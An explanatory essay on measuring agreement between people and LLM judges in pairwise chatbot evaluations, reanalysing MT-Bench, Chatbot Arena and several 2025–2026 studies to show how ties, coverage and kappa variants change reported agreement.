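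Suppose the two raters' impressions follow a bivariate normal distribution, meaning that each follows a bell curve and the two are linked by a correlation r. If each impression is a shared reaction to the answers plus some private noise, and the noise is equally large for both raters, r is the shared part's fraction of the total variance. With a forced choice and a cut in the middle, the probability that the raters agree is

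agreement = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

A drawing makes the formula easy to check. The second rater's impression is r times the first rater's, plus independent noise. If one axis shows the first impression and the other shows the noise, scaled to the same spread, the cases form a round cloud that is equally dense in every direction. Each rater switches from A to B along a straight line through the centre, and the angle between the two lines is arccos(r). The raters disagree in the two opposite wedges with that angle, which together hold arccos(r)/π of the cases. They agree in the remaining 1 − arccos(r)/π, which is the expression above.

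Replacing the ties in the invented table with coin tosses gave 70% agreement, which corresponds to wedges of 54 degrees and an r of about 0.59. Agreement of 60% would imply an r of 0.31, and 80% would imply 0.81. The formula does not apply once ties have been dropped, because the close cases are missing. Putting in 79% would give an r of about 0.80, which is far too high.

The polychoric correlation extends the idea to more than two options. It estimates each rater's cuts from how often that rater chose each option, then finds the r that makes the observed table most likely. Two raters can therefore have a high correlation even if one says "much better" often and the other rarely does, whereas that mismatch would lower kappa. For the invented table, the polychoric correlation is about 0.59 from the five-point votes and 0.64 from the three-way votes. With only 100 pairs, that difference is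 well within the margin of error.

The model can also predict agreement under different formats. In the table below, r stays at 0.59 and the raters' habits stay the same, so only the format changes.

| Format, with r = 0.59 | Agreement | Kappa | Linear kappa | Quadratic kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | 70% | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Three-way | 56% | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Three-way, ties dropped | 79% | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
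| Five-point | 35% | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.54 |

Agreement falls from 79% to 35% even though the raters' impressions have not changed. A drop like the one from 79% to 42% is therefore not evidence that a finer scale made people judge worse. Ordinary kappa also falls, so a lower kappa on a five-point scale is not evidence of worse judgment either.

In *Dependence of Weighted Kappa Coefficients on the Number of Categories*, Brenner and Kliebsch (1996) expect quadratic kappa to rise with the number of categories under a wide range of conditions, and linear kappa to be less sensitive to that number. The last two columns match these findings. In this model, quadratic kappa would keep rising towards 0.59 as the scale became finer, because the votes would get closer to the impressions.

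### When the model fails

The invented table does not fit the model perfectly. With r at 0.59, the model predicts about five shared ties and almost no pairs in which one rater chose "A much better" and the other "B much better", but the table has eight shared ties and two such pairs. Real votes could differ from the model in the same ways, because nearly identical answers would produce more shared ties than a bell curve predicts, and raters who want different things from a chatbot would produce more of these opposite ratings.

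Zhang and colleagues found that in 11% of the comparisons in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2, at least one person significantly preferred one answer while another significantly preferred the other. They attribute most disagreements to individual taste, such as how long an answer should be, rather than to error. If half the raters always preferred the longer answer and half always preferred the shorter one, two raters picked at random would agree half the time and the correlation r would be zero, just as if everyone were guessing. A single correlation can't distinguish these two cases, but asking the same people twice would.

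The tie option is also a problem because the model places every tie in the middle of the scale, even one from a rater who doesn't know which answer is better.

Finally, the model assumes that a new format only moves the cuts and doesn't change raters' impressions. If the impressions do change, no coefficient can correct for it. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give a reason to doubt the assumption in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, although they studied absolute ratings. Twelve graduate students and six language models scored the same 150 items from 0 to 5, from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100. Fractions were allowed on every scale, so a rater could have expressed the same opinion on all three. The people and the models nevertheless agreed best on the 0–5 scale and worst on the 0–10 scale.

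### Which coefficient to use

The polychoric correlation is the best of these measures for comparing studies that used different formats, provided that the researchers published the full table of votes and the correlation's underlying model fits that table reasonably well. Linear kappa is a rough substitute if the researchers kept the ties. The other measures suit narrower purposes.

| What a researcher wants to know | Measure | Invented table |
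|---|---|---|
| How often two people name the same winner when both name one | Direction agreement, with coverage | 79%, on 68% of pairs |
| Whether two people choose the same label more often than their habits would produce | Cohen's kappa | 0.41 three-way, 0.27 five-point |
| How close their labels are, with each step counting equally | Linear weighted kappa | 0.43 five-point |
| How close their labels are, when only large gaps matter much | Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.54 five-point |
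| The same, with many raters or missing votes | Krippendorff's alpha, with its distance measure | 0.27 or 0.54 five-point |
| How closely the impressions behind the votes are related | Polychoric correlation | about 0.6 |

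## MT-Bench: why the same experts agree 81% or 63% of the time

Researchers still rely on the 2023 MT-Bench study, although every model in it is long out of date. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) credits it with establishing the use of language models as judges. The MT-Bench abstract reports that GPT-4 agrees with people more than 80% of the time, the same level as agreement between people. That figure leaves out ties, but the published tables contain enough counts to work out how often the experts agreed across all the comparisons.

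### How the experts voted

GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude-v1, Vicuna-13B, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B each answered all 80 questions. These six models form 15 pairs, so there were 1,200 possible comparisons for each part of the questions. Zheng and colleagues paid each expert $20 to judge 20 questions. For each question, the expert read two anonymous answers to the first part, voted, and then did the same for the follow-up. The study collected about 3,000 votes.

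Some features of the design probably raised agreement. Experts could skip up to five questions if they were not confident, and on some questions, such as maths problems, they could look at a reference solution. The models also differed widely in quality. LLaMA-13B had no training as an assistant, so many comparisons involving it must have been easy. Among decisive votes, GPT-4's agreement with the experts ranged from 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for the most lopsided pairs. Agreement between experts presumably varied in a similar way, so a new study of today's leading chatbots, which are much closer in quality, would probably find lower agreement.

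Whenever an expert's vote differed from GPT-4's, the interface also showed the expert GPT-4's reasoning and asked whether it was reasonable. Experts said yes in 75% of cases, and in 34% they were willing to change their vote. Zheng and colleagues do not say whether their agreement tables use the original votes or the changed ones. If they use the changed ones, the tables overstate how often experts agree with GPT-4. They would probably also overstate agreement among experts, because every change moved an expert towards GPT-4's vote.

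### Inside the 63% and the 81%

On the first part of each question, experts agreed in 63% of 721 cases when ties were included and 81% of 479 cases when ties were excluded. On the second part, they agreed in 67% of 707 cases with ties included and 82% of 474 with ties excluded.

The tables label these counts as votes, but the other published counts suggest that they are pairs of votes. GPT-4 gave one verdict per comparison, and for the first part the tables compare those verdicts with 1,343 individual expert votes and with 821 majority verdicts. So the experts cast 1,343 votes on 821 comparisons. The tables also compare 892 expert votes with a majority verdict, which would make sense if Zheng and colleagues left out comparisons with only one vote. In that case, 451 comparisons had a single vote and the other 370 averaged 2.4 votes each. Those 370 would produce at least 674 pairs of votes,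 so 721 is a plausible number of pairs but too low to be the number of votes.

The 721 pairs fall into four groups, whose sizes follow from the two agreement rates. Excluding ties, 81% of 479 is 388, so the experts named the same winner in 388 pairs and opposite winners in the other 91. Including ties, 63% of 721 is 454, so both experts must have voted for a tie in another 66 pairs. In the remaining 176, one expert voted for a tie and the other named a winner.

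| Two experts' votes | First part | Second part |
|---|---|---|
| Same winner | 388 | 389 |
| Both a tie | 66 | 85 |
| One tie, one winner | 176 | 148 |
| Opposite winners | 91 | 85 |
| All pairs | 721 | 707 |

These counts are estimates because the published percentages are rounded. In either column, the rows without ties could be off by two pairs and the rows with ties by five. The calculation also assumes that every pair counted equally.

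In about two thirds of the disagreements on the first part (176 of 267), one expert called a tie and the other preferred an answer. In the rest, the experts preferred different answers. Dropping ties removes all 176 of the first kind but far fewer agreements, because experts agreed only 27% of the time on the 242 pairs with at least one tie.

When one expert named a winner, a second expert named the same one 68% of the time, called a tie 16% of the time and named the other answer 16% of the time. When one expert called a tie, a second expert did so only 43% of the time. Ties made up about 21% of all votes, even though the instructions asked experts to use them "sparsely". That word is vague, and experts who read it differently would disagree about ties even if they saw the answers the same way.

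Agreement on the first part is 75% if ties get half credit and about 71% if coin tosses replace them. The coin-toss figure is the better estimate of how often these experts would have agreed without a tie button, though Hui and Berberich's search-engine experiment suggests it might be a little low. Kappa is about 0.43 with ties and 0.62 without, assuming experts chose the left and right answers equally often.

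When ties are counted, agreement is four points higher on the second part than on the first, mostly because experts agreed on 85 ties instead of 66. They named the same winner about equally often on both parts. Agreement differs by one point when ties are excluded.

### Does GPT-4 agree with people as often as people do?

Zheng and colleagues used GPT-4 as a judge in two ways. It either compared two answers directly or rated each answer on its own from 1 to 10. The researchers then compared the ratings and counted equal ratings as a tie. They also tested Claude-v1 as a judge, using direct comparisons.

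| Agreement with an expert, first part | With ties | Without ties | Coverage | Same winner, out of all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another expert | 63% | 81% | 66% | 54% |
| GPT-4, comparing | 66% | 85% | 64% | 54% |
| GPT-4, rating | 60% | 85% | 58% | 49% |
| Claude-v1, comparing | 54% | 85% | 48% | 41% |

The first two columns come from the paper, and the last two follow from its counts.

When GPT-4 compared answers directly, it agreed with experts about as often as they agreed with one another, with or without ties. On the first part, its agreement rate was three points higher than the experts' with ties and four points higher without. On the second part, it was one point lower with ties (66% against 67%) and three points higher without (85% against 82%). These differences are too small to show that GPT-4 agreed with experts more often than they agreed with one another. Only about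 370 comparisons on the first part had more than one expert vote, so the human figures have a margin of error of roughly five points either way.

GPT-4's disagreements with experts also break down much like experts' disagreements with each other. On about 24% of comparisons, one of the two judges called a tie and the other picked a winner, the same rate as for two experts. GPT-4 and an expert picked opposite winners on a little under 10%, compared with almost 13% for two experts.

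The claim is weaker for GPT-4's ratings, because whether they do better than a second expert depends on whether ties are counted. Without ties, GPT-4 again appears to do better, by 85% to 81%. With ties, it does worse, by 60% to 63% on the first part and by 59% to 67% on the second. This matters because Zheng and colleagues used the cheaper rating method to calculate the MT-Bench scores of the models they evaluated. An average over 160 answers can still rank models well even if many individual comparisons come out as ties, but the "over 80%" in the abstract is little evidence of how well the ratings separate two particular answers.

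The effect of ties is clearest between GPT-4's two methods, which agree on 97% of 662 comparisons when ties are excluded and on 70% of 1,138 when ties are included. Nearly all of their disagreements involve a tie. On about 320 comparisons, one method named a winner and the other produced a tie, while the two methods chose opposite winners on only about 20.

### Individuals and majorities

A judge can beat the human baseline just by siding with the majority, as in the earlier example of votes for A, A and B. A simple model shows how large this effect might be. Suppose one answer in each comparison really is better, and all experts pick it equally often and make mistakes independently. Two experts who agree 81% of the time would then each be right about 89% of the time. A judge that agrees with them 85% of the time would be right about 94% of the time. Even a perfect judge would agree with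 an individual expert only about 89% of the time, because the expert would be wrong in the other cases.

This model doesn't include differences in taste between real experts, so the 94% should not be taken literally. But it shows that a judge can score four points above the human baseline without doing anything unusual, and that no judge can get close to 100% on this measure.

Zheng and colleagues estimated the true limit by measuring how often each expert agreed with the majority of the experts who voted on the same comparison. This agreement, which they call the upper bound for a judge, was 81% with ties and 90% without. (The 81% agreement between two experts without ties is a separate figure.) GPT-4 fell 15 points short of that bound with ties, at 66%, and five points short without ties, at 85%.

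This upper bound is looser than it looks, because each expert's own vote counts toward the majority. Most of the comparisons with more than one vote seem to have had exactly two. If the two experts agree, both match the majority, and if they disagree, there is no majority and the scoring rule gives each of them half credit. Agreement with the majority is then halfway between agreement with another expert and 100%. Halfway between 63% and 100% is 81.5%, and halfway between 81% and 100% is 90.5%, almost exactly the published figures.

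The bound is correct, because no judge could beat the majority's score on these comparisons. But a judge could reach it only by predicting each expert's actual vote, including personal quirks. A fairer human benchmark would compare each expert with the majority of the *other* experts, which gives the same 63% and 81% when each comparison has two votes. GPT-4 agreed with the majority 67% of the time with ties and 85% without. This is close to its agreement with individual experts, probably because more than half of those majorities were a single person's vote.

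### How a self-contradiction becomes a tie

LLM judges often favour an answer because of its position. To control for this, Zheng and colleagues showed each judge every pair of answers twice, swapping their order the second time. They recorded a win only if the judge chose the same answer both times, and a tie if it contradicted itself.

For the two answers about business etiquette in Japan, GPT-4 preferred whichever came first. Both times it said that answer was more detailed, citing dress and language for Answer A and titles and eye contact for Answer B. Under the rule, these confident but opposite verdicts count as one tie. If Ben, the rater who saw no difference between the answers, had been one of the experts, GPT-4 would be counted as agreeing with him.

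Recording a tie when a judge's verdict changes with the order of the answers is a cautious and sensible rule for building a ranking, but it creates two problems for measuring agreement. If ties are included, the judge's contradictions count as agreement whenever a person votes for a tie. If ties are excluded, the contradictions are left out of the calculation. A judge that always chose the first answer would produce only ties, so it would agree with about 21% of the experts' votes when ties are included and have no score when they are excluded.

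Claude-v1 came closer to that extreme than one might guess from its 85%. In a separate test of position bias, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each first-part question twice and asked the judges to compare the two answers. Claude-v1 gave consistent verdicts on 24% of these pairs and favoured the first answer on 75%. GPT-3.5 was consistent on 46% and GPT-4 on 65%. This test is hard because the answers were so similar that even people could not always tell them apart. A judge should be more consistent on answers from different models. GPT-4 was consistent on 67.5% of pairs when comparing GPT-3.5 with Claude-v1, and on 98.8% when comparing GPT-3.5 with LLaMA-13B.

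Even so, the main results confirm the difference between the judges. Without ties, Claude-v1 and GPT-4 both agree with individual experts 85% of the time, and Claude-v1 agrees with the majority slightly more often (86% against 85%). Claude-v1 would therefore also match human judges by the standard in the abstract. With ties, it agrees with an expert 54% of the time, nine points below the rate for a second expert.

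### Coverage, the number that goes missing

GPT-4 and Claude-v1 are very different judges, but both can reach 85% agreement when ties are left out because their figures cover different shares of the comparisons. GPT-4's figure covers 64% and Claude-v1's covers 48%. Claude-v1 does well when it gives a stable answer, and those comparisons are probably the easier ones.

The same thing happened with votes from Chatbot Arena. Zheng and colleagues compared a random sample of about 3,000 votes by members of the public with verdicts from four judges.

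| Agreement with an Arena voter | With ties | Without ties | Coverage | Same winner, out of all votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, comparing | 64% | 87% | 63% | 55% |
| GPT-4, rating | 60% | 85% | 59% | 50% |
| GPT-3.5, comparing | 54% | 83% | 51% | 42% |
| Claude-v1, comparing | 53% | 84% | 48% | 40% |

GPT-4 leads Claude-v1 by 11 points with ties included but by only three without them. The tie rule also changes the order of the bottom two judges, though by margins too small to mean much. Zheng and colleagues point out that the judges reach similar agreement when they name a winner, but that GPT-4 names one much more often and shows less position bias.

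The last column multiplies agreement without ties by coverage, which gives the share of all votes on which the judge and the voter named the same winner. GPT-4 matched the voter's winner on 55% of votes and Claude-v1 on 40%. This 15-point gap is wider than the gap in agreement with ties, because that measure also counts shared ties, and Claude-v1 had roughly 380 of those against 270 for GPT-4. Many of Claude-v1's shared ties are probably accidental, given how often it contradicted itself in the position test.

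No judge can reach 100% on this measure, because voters also called ties. It works well for ranking judges on the same votes, since the voters' ties lower every judge's score equally, but badly for comparing judges across datasets where people call ties at different rates.

A judge that Zheng and colleagues trained illustrates the same point. They fine-tuned Vicuna-13B, a small open model, on 20,000 Arena votes and tested it on the same sample. It agreed with voters 85.5% of the time without ties, less than two points behind GPT-4, and 56.8% of the time with ties, about seven points behind. They describe it as a promising cheap replacement for GPT-4. That would be easier to accept when the judge may decline to name a winner than when the user needs an answer every time.

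The Arena figures have no human baseline because each Arena comparison has only one voter. The claim that judges match human agreement is therefore based only on the MT-Bench experts.

### Judges checked against people in 2026

The tie problem persists with newer judges. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) studied whether safety training makes chatbots less helpful, and whether it does so more in some languages than in others. The study used harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program). GPT-5-mini compared each model's answer with one from a version of the model whose tendency to refuse had been removed.

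To check this judge, one native speaker each of English, Korean and Chinese compared just under 100 pairs of answers in the win-tie-loss format.

| Language | Pairs | With ties | Without ties | Coverage | Opposite winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 98 | 77.6% | 93.0% | 58% | 4 |
| Korean | 98 | 76.5% | 87.8% | 76% | 9 |
| Chinese | 96 | 77.1% | 89.6% | 70% | 7 |

When ties are counted, agreement is nearly identical in the three languages, with kappa between 0.63 and 0.66. Without ties, English is five points ahead of Korean but has the lowest coverage. The low coverage does not indicate a poor judge here, because the English speaker and the judge agreed on a tie for 23 pairs, compared with 10 in Korean and 14 in Chinese. Coverage falls whether both raters call a tie or only one does, so a reader needs the full table of votes to tell which happened. With samples this small, the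 differences between languages could also be due to chance.

The judge and the annotators disagreed on 67 of the 292 pairs. They chose opposite winners on 20, and on the other 47, or 70% of the disagreements, one side called a tie. That share is close to the two thirds among the MT-Bench experts.

Of the 67 disagreements, 20 were reversals, which contradicts Yoon and colleagues' conclusion that the disagreement is "confined to the tie boundary". In the other 47, the person who voted for a tie might have leaned either way or not at all, so the votes can't support their claim that both sides agree on the direction and differ only on whether the gap is large enough.

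Agreement with ties is still much higher here than the 66% between GPT-4 and the MT-Bench experts. GPT-5-mini may be a better judge. The comparisons may also have been easier, because one of the models sometimes refused to answer, and almost anyone would call a refusal less helpful than an answer. Each language had only one annotator, so there is no way to know how often two people would have agreed on these pairs.

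*ReFigBench*, the benchmark of rebuilt scientific figures, also uses human labels, and its results show how much a researcher can raise agreement by lowering coverage. Its LLM judge scored slides from 0 to 100. With ties included, the judge's kappa with people was only 0.25 to 0.28, far below the kappas in Yoon and colleagues' study.

The researchers also reported agreement separately for small and large differences in the judge's scores. We can use those figures to work out how agreement would change if the judge called a tie whenever two scores were too close.

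| Smallest difference that counts as a win | Agreement without ties | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Any difference | 72% | 70% |
| 2 points | 75% | 63% |
| 5 points | 80% | 49% |
| 10 points | 87% | 29% |

All four rows use the same judge, scores and human votes. A researcher who wanted to report agreement above 80% could set the threshold slightly above five points, and readers could not tell from the percentage alone that it covered less than half of the comparisons.

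The judge's agreement with people rose with the gap between its scores, from 47% when they differed by less than two points, about what guessing would give, to 87% when they differed by at least ten. A judge whose confidence tracks its accuracy this well is useful, particularly if people can review the close cases. But two judges' agreement without ties can be compared only at the same coverage. Including ties doesn't fully solve this problem. Three-way agreement barely changed when differences of up to 0, 2 or 5 points counted as ties (51.2%, 52.6% and 50.9%), because a wider threshold matched more of people's ties but fewer of their winners.

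### Labels from a program instead of people

Some agreement figures for LLM judges do not involve people. *AgentJudgeBench* tests how well judges assess an AI agent's plan for using software tools, for instance to check whether a bank transaction looks unusual. The judges gave each plan four absolute ratings of 0, 0.5 or 1, covering the choice of tools, their inputs, their order and whether the plan dealt with the whole request. A program produced the reference scores by comparing each plan with a known correct one.

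The half mark works much like a tie here. When six judges could see the correct plan, pairs of them agreed on the rating 79% of the time on average, with a kappa of 0.42. Between 94% and 97% of their disagreements involved a half mark, which implies that one judge gave full marks and another gave zero on only about 1% of ratings. Collapsing the scale to pass or fail would remove many of these disagreements, but a researcher would first have to decide whether a half mark is a pass. That decision could make a judge that gives many half marks look either generous or strict.

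Instructions can shift raw agreement in the same way. In another condition, the judges could not see the correct plan and were instructed to give full marks by default. Agreement between judges rose to 93%, although they had less information. Verma and colleagues attribute the rise to the prompt pushing the ratings together, not to real consensus.

Annotators also checked the program's 480 ratings of 120 difficult plans and accepted 445 of them, or 93%. This was an easier test than independent rating, because the annotators saw the program's scores before deciding whether they agreed, and only one person checked each plan.

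Replacing the program's scores with the human verdicts changed the order of the judges. QwQ-32B fell from first place to third, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from last to second. If the annotators corrected only 35 of 480 ratings, no judge's average could change by more than 7.3 points, but four of the six changed by more. The two sets of results must also differ in some other way, so the change in order should be treated with some caution. At the least, a judge's agreement with a program should not be compared with the 81% or 63% from MT-Bench as though both measured agreement with people.

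### Choosing a judge by its agreement

A poor measure of agreement does the most damage when a developer uses it to choose which judge to deploy. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, using 11 rating tasks and eight commercial language models. When two ratings both seem reasonable, a person and a language model judge may choose different ones, and the judge then loses credit for a rating the person would also have accepted.

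Their alternative is to let raters mark every option they consider reasonable. Judges selected by the usual single-choice method performed up to 30% worse than judges selected with these fuller ratings. The 30% is the worst case, and some of the tasks were not comparisons of chatbot answers.

The finding nevertheless suggests that, in the 176 MT-Bench pairs where one expert called a tie and the other named a winner, some experts may have considered both votes reasonable and differed only in which one they chose. The three-way votes can't distinguish these experts from those who saw the answers differently, but Guerdan and colleagues' method would.

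## Chatbot Arena: what one vote per comparison can and cannot show

Researchers could measure agreement between people on MT-Bench because several experts voted on the same pairs of answers. Chatbot Arena has collected far more votes, but it asks only one person about each pair. Its votes show how often each model wins but not how often two people agree, so researchers have to bring in extra raters to measure that.

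### How the voting works

A visitor asks a question, reads two anonymous answers, and presses one of four buttons: "A is better", "B is better", "tie" or "both are bad". In the version Chiang and colleagues described in 2024, visitors who couldn't choose could keep chatting with both models until they preferred one. The site showed the models' names only after the vote and did not count votes from conversations that revealed a model's name.

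The procedure is much the same in late 2026. Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, a help page updated on 20 November, describes the same sequence of prompt, pair of answers, vote and reveal. The chat can continue after a vote, but with two new models. If the user picked a winner in the last vote, both new models receive the winning answer as part of the conversation, according to LMArena (2025), as the company was then called. After "tie" or "both are bad", each receives the answer from its own side. In the set of 140,000 votes that LMArena released with this explanation, about 70% were the first in their conversation, and the longest conversation ran to 118 votes.

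Some newer votes cannot be ties. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site has been turning 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into battles since March 2026, and it began counting these votes on 12 May. Visitors can skip the vote, but Arena discards the skips, so every remaining vote has a winner. The leaderboard therefore mixes votes that allow ties with votes that don't. If these battles became more common, the share of ties on the site would fall even if visitors' opinions stayed the same.

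### One win rate, many possible levels of agreement

Normally, only the person who wrote the prompt votes on the answers. The main exception was Arena's video section, which opened in August 2025 on the chat service Discord and let several people vote on the same pair of clips. In March 2026, Arena limited those votes to the prompt's author too. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K* notes that prompts almost never recur across pairs of models in the 2025 data, so researchers also cannot match up different visitors who asked the same thing.

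A model's win rate gives only a lower limit on how much people agree. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues, 2026) assumes that each prompt has its own probability that a person will prefer one model's answer. In the paper's example, this probability is 90% on one prompt and 60% on another, so the model wins 75% of votes overall. Two people would agree 82% of the time on the first prompt (0.9² + 0.1²) and 52% of the time on the second, for an average of 67%.

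But a 75% win rate could also occur if everybody agreed on every prompt and the model gave the better answer on three quarters of them. Agreement would then be 100%. Or every prompt could split people 75 to 25, which would make agreement 62.5%, the lowest possible with that win rate. With one vote per prompt, all three cases produce the same data.

The lack of second votes also makes careless voters harder to catch. Chiang and colleagues could not check a visitor against other people who had read the same answers, so they compared each visitor's votes with past votes on the same pairs of models. They tested this on 25 visitors whose prompts were repetitive or meaningless and 25 normal visitors. At the stricter of two settings, the method flagged 14 visitors, 13 of them correctly, but missed 12 of the 25 bad voters. Arena added a filter for statistically unusual voters to its leaderboard in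 September 2025.

### Asking experts to vote again

To check the quality of the public's votes, Chiang and colleagues had experts judge a random sample of the same battles from two pairings, GPT-4-Turbo against Llama-2-13B and GPT-4-Turbo against GPT-3.5-Turbo. They report 160 battles, but the published win rates only make sense if that means 160 for each pairing. The experts, graduate students at UC Berkeley, saw the prompts and answers without the models' names and checked facts with outside sources such as search engines. Each battle took them three to five minutes.

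The visitor's original vote matched an expert's between 72.8% and 83.1% of the time. The two experts matched each other 89.8% of the time on the Llama battles and 79.4% on the GPT-3.5 battles.

Chiang and colleagues attribute most disagreement between experts to prompts with no single correct answer, where a person could argue for either response. They estimate the further gap between experts and the public at 5 to 10 points, and attribute it mostly to visitors making mistakes or overlooking factual errors.

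That estimate is about right on average, but the pairings differ widely. On the Llama battles, the experts agreed with each other 12 to 17 percentage points more often than with the public. On the GPT-3.5 battles there was hardly any gap, and the public agreed with expert 2 (83.1%) more often than expert 1 did (79.4%), so visitors' mistakes can't fully explain the disagreement on those battles.

The visitor and the expert can also disagree without either making a mistake, because the visitor knows what they wanted from the prompt and the expert has to guess. An expert may mark down a short answer as incomplete when the visitor only wanted a quick reply. The study therefore measures agreement between the person who asked and a careful outsider. Nobody can work out from these votes how often two members of the public would agree. GPT-4-Turbo won 81.2% of the public's votes against Llama, so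 by the reasoning above, two visitors would have agreed between 70% and 100% of the time.

### How much agreement the stronger model explains

GPT-4-Turbo was much stronger than its opponent in both pairings, so raters who voted for it most of the time would often agree even if they had nothing else in common. The frequency of this agreement can be calculated from the published win rates.

| GPT-4-Turbo's win rate | Public | Expert 1 | Expert 2 |
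|---|---|---|---|
| Against Llama-2-13B | 81.2% | 89.4% | 86.9% |
| Against GPT-3.5-Turbo | 76.3% | 82.5% | 89.4% |

If the two experts voted independently on the Llama battles, each favouring GPT-4-Turbo at their usual rate, both would choose it in 0.894 × 0.869 = 77.7% of battles and both would vote against it in 0.106 × 0.131 = 1.4%. Their expected agreement is therefore 79%. The same calculation for the public and expert 1 gives 0.812 × 0.894 + 0.188 × 0.106, or 75%.

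The win rates and agreement figures together also imply how many battles both raters decided against GPT-4-Turbo. For example, the public decided against it in 30 Llama battles and expert 1 in 17. They disagreed on about 43 battles, so both decided against it in about two.

| Raters | Agreement | Expected | Kappa | Both against GPT-4-Turbo | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Llama-2-13B* | | | | | |
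| Expert 1, expert 2 | 89.8% | 79% | 0.51 | 11 | 2 |
| Public, expert 1 | 72.8% | 75% | −0.07 | 2 | 3 |
| Public, expert 2 | 77.8% | 73% | 0.18 | 8 | 4 |
| *GPT-3.5-Turbo* | | | | | |
| Expert 1, expert 2 | 79.4% | 76% | 0.15 | 6 | 3 |
| Public, expert 1 | 73.8% | 67% | 0.20 | 12 | 7 |
| Public, expert 2 | 83.1% | 71% | 0.42 | 14 | 4 |

With 160 battles, agreement between unrelated votes would usually fall within four or five points of the expected figure. Agreement was far outside that range between the experts on the Llama battles and between the public and expert 2 on the GPT-3.5 battles, so each pair clearly recognised many of the same exceptions. The 72.8% agreement between the public and expert 1 is no higher than their general preference for GPT-4-Turbo would produce. The other three results are only slightly above their expected figures.

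These numbers partly support Chiang and colleagues' explanation. When one expert thought Llama did better, the other often agreed, probably for shared reasons, such as an error they both found by looking something up. Most of the public's votes for Llama were in other battles. In the GPT-3.5 battles, however, the public picked out 14 of the 17 exceptions that expert 2 found, while expert 1 picked out only six of them.

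As in the earlier example of a strong and a weak model, kappa is higher when calculated from the winner's screen position, where the baseline is about 50%. The experts' kappa on the Llama battles rises to 0.80, and even the kappa between the public and expert 1 reaches 0.46.

The agreement that the position baseline measures is enough for a leaderboard, because the raters didn't know which model wrote each answer and had to recognise GPT-4-Turbo's better answers from the text. A developer who trains a reward model on individual votes also wants people to agree on the exceptions, where GPT-4-Turbo's answer isn't better, and the evidence for that agreement is much weaker.

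All of this assumes that every vote was a win or a loss, but Chiang and colleagues do not say how they treated ties. Every win rate equals a whole number of wins out of 160 battles. If a tie had counted as half a win, some totals would probably have ended in a half, so either there were no ties or a tie counted as a failure to win. If ties counted that way, the votes "against" GPT-4-Turbo include them, and expected agreement would be at most one to four points lower.

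The results would look worse if the agreement figures excluded ties, because GPT-4-Turbo would then have a larger share of the votes and expected agreement would be higher. It seems unlikely that ties were excluded, at least for the GPT-3.5 battles, where all three human agreement figures are also whole numbers out of 160.

### What a draw means

Draws are too common on Arena to ignore. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined three sets of Arena battles: 106,000 between text models, 24,000 between models that search the web and 30,000 between models that read images. Roughly 30% to 40% of the battles in each set were draws. The paper describes only three outcomes (win, loss and draw), so its draws presumably include votes for "both are bad".

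Rating systems borrowed from chess treat a draw as evidence that the players are equally good, and move their ratings closer together. This makes sense in chess, but a question put to two chatbots may be too easy to show which is better. Chiang and colleagues describe a visitor who asked which of two films, from 1932 and 2003, came out first. GPT-4 and the weaker Llama-2-70B both answered correctly in almost the same words. Moving GPT-4's rating towards Llama's because of this tie would be a mistake, as the question gave GPT-4 no chance to do better. When an LLM judge compared the two models on 30 prompts per topic, GPT-4's win rate was 97% on programming games in Python but only 53% on film recommendations.

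Tang and colleagues tested whether draws provide much information about relative strength. They went through the battles in order, using the current ratings to predict whether each would be a win, a loss or a draw, then updating the ratings with the actual result. They did this with four rating systems, with and without the updates after draws. Skipping those updates improved the predictions by about 1% to 3%, even though the predictions still had to cover draws. Skipping the same number of updates at random didn't help.

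Those percentages are relative, so the gains are small. With the Bradley-Terry model on the search battles, for example, accuracy rose from 46.3% to 47.3%. But discarding a third of the data would normally make predictions worse, so even unchanged accuracy would have suggested that draws carry little information about which model is better.

To find out what does predict a draw, the researchers then had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 prompts from 0 to 5 for difficulty and for subjectivity. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on prompts with the lowest difficulty rating and 1.35 times as likely on those with the lowest subjectivity rating. If other prompts end in a draw 35% of the time, the least difficult ones would do so about 48% of the time. The most subjective prompts, many of them perhaps creative tasks, produced fewer draws than usual.

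The gap between the two models' ratings mattered less. Across the 106,000 text battles, the draw rate barely changed as the gap widened, except in the tenth of battles with the widest gaps, where it fell by 4% to 11%. This seems to conflict with Lee's finding that closely matched pairs of models get more ties, but both can be true. Lee compared averages for whole pairs of models, and averaging out the differences between prompts makes even a small tendency visible.

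Easy prompts do not explain most draws either. The draw rate differed clearly from the average only at the lowest difficulty rating and the two extremes of subjectivity, so many draws must come from ordinary prompts on which the visitor couldn't choose.

Agreement figures also depend on the kind of tie. Dropping ties raised agreement in MT-Bench because the experts seldom agreed on them, but its questions were chosen to be hard. When a simple factual question gets two correct answers, two people would probably both vote for a tie. Arena has more easy questions, so dropping ties might raise agreement less there, but we can't check this with only one vote per battle.

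### Merging "tie" with "both are bad"

A voter who chooses "both are bad" picks no winner, as with a tie, but also rates both answers in absolute terms. A plain "tie" includes no such rating, and Arena acknowledged in July 2026 that it may mean two strong answers or two weak ones. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that avoids this ambiguity by offering "both good" and "both bad" instead. However, that leaderboard has no button for two mediocre answers, and it counts either option as half a win for each model in the ranking.

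Treating "tie" and "both are bad" as the same vote is reasonable for a ranking, because neither favours a model. But merging categories can raise exact agreement, because one person's "tie" then matches another's "both are bad".

Merging also hides whether a prompt was easy or hard. A question so easy that both models succeed goes in the same category as one so hard that both fail. A developer choosing what to work on would want to tell them apart.

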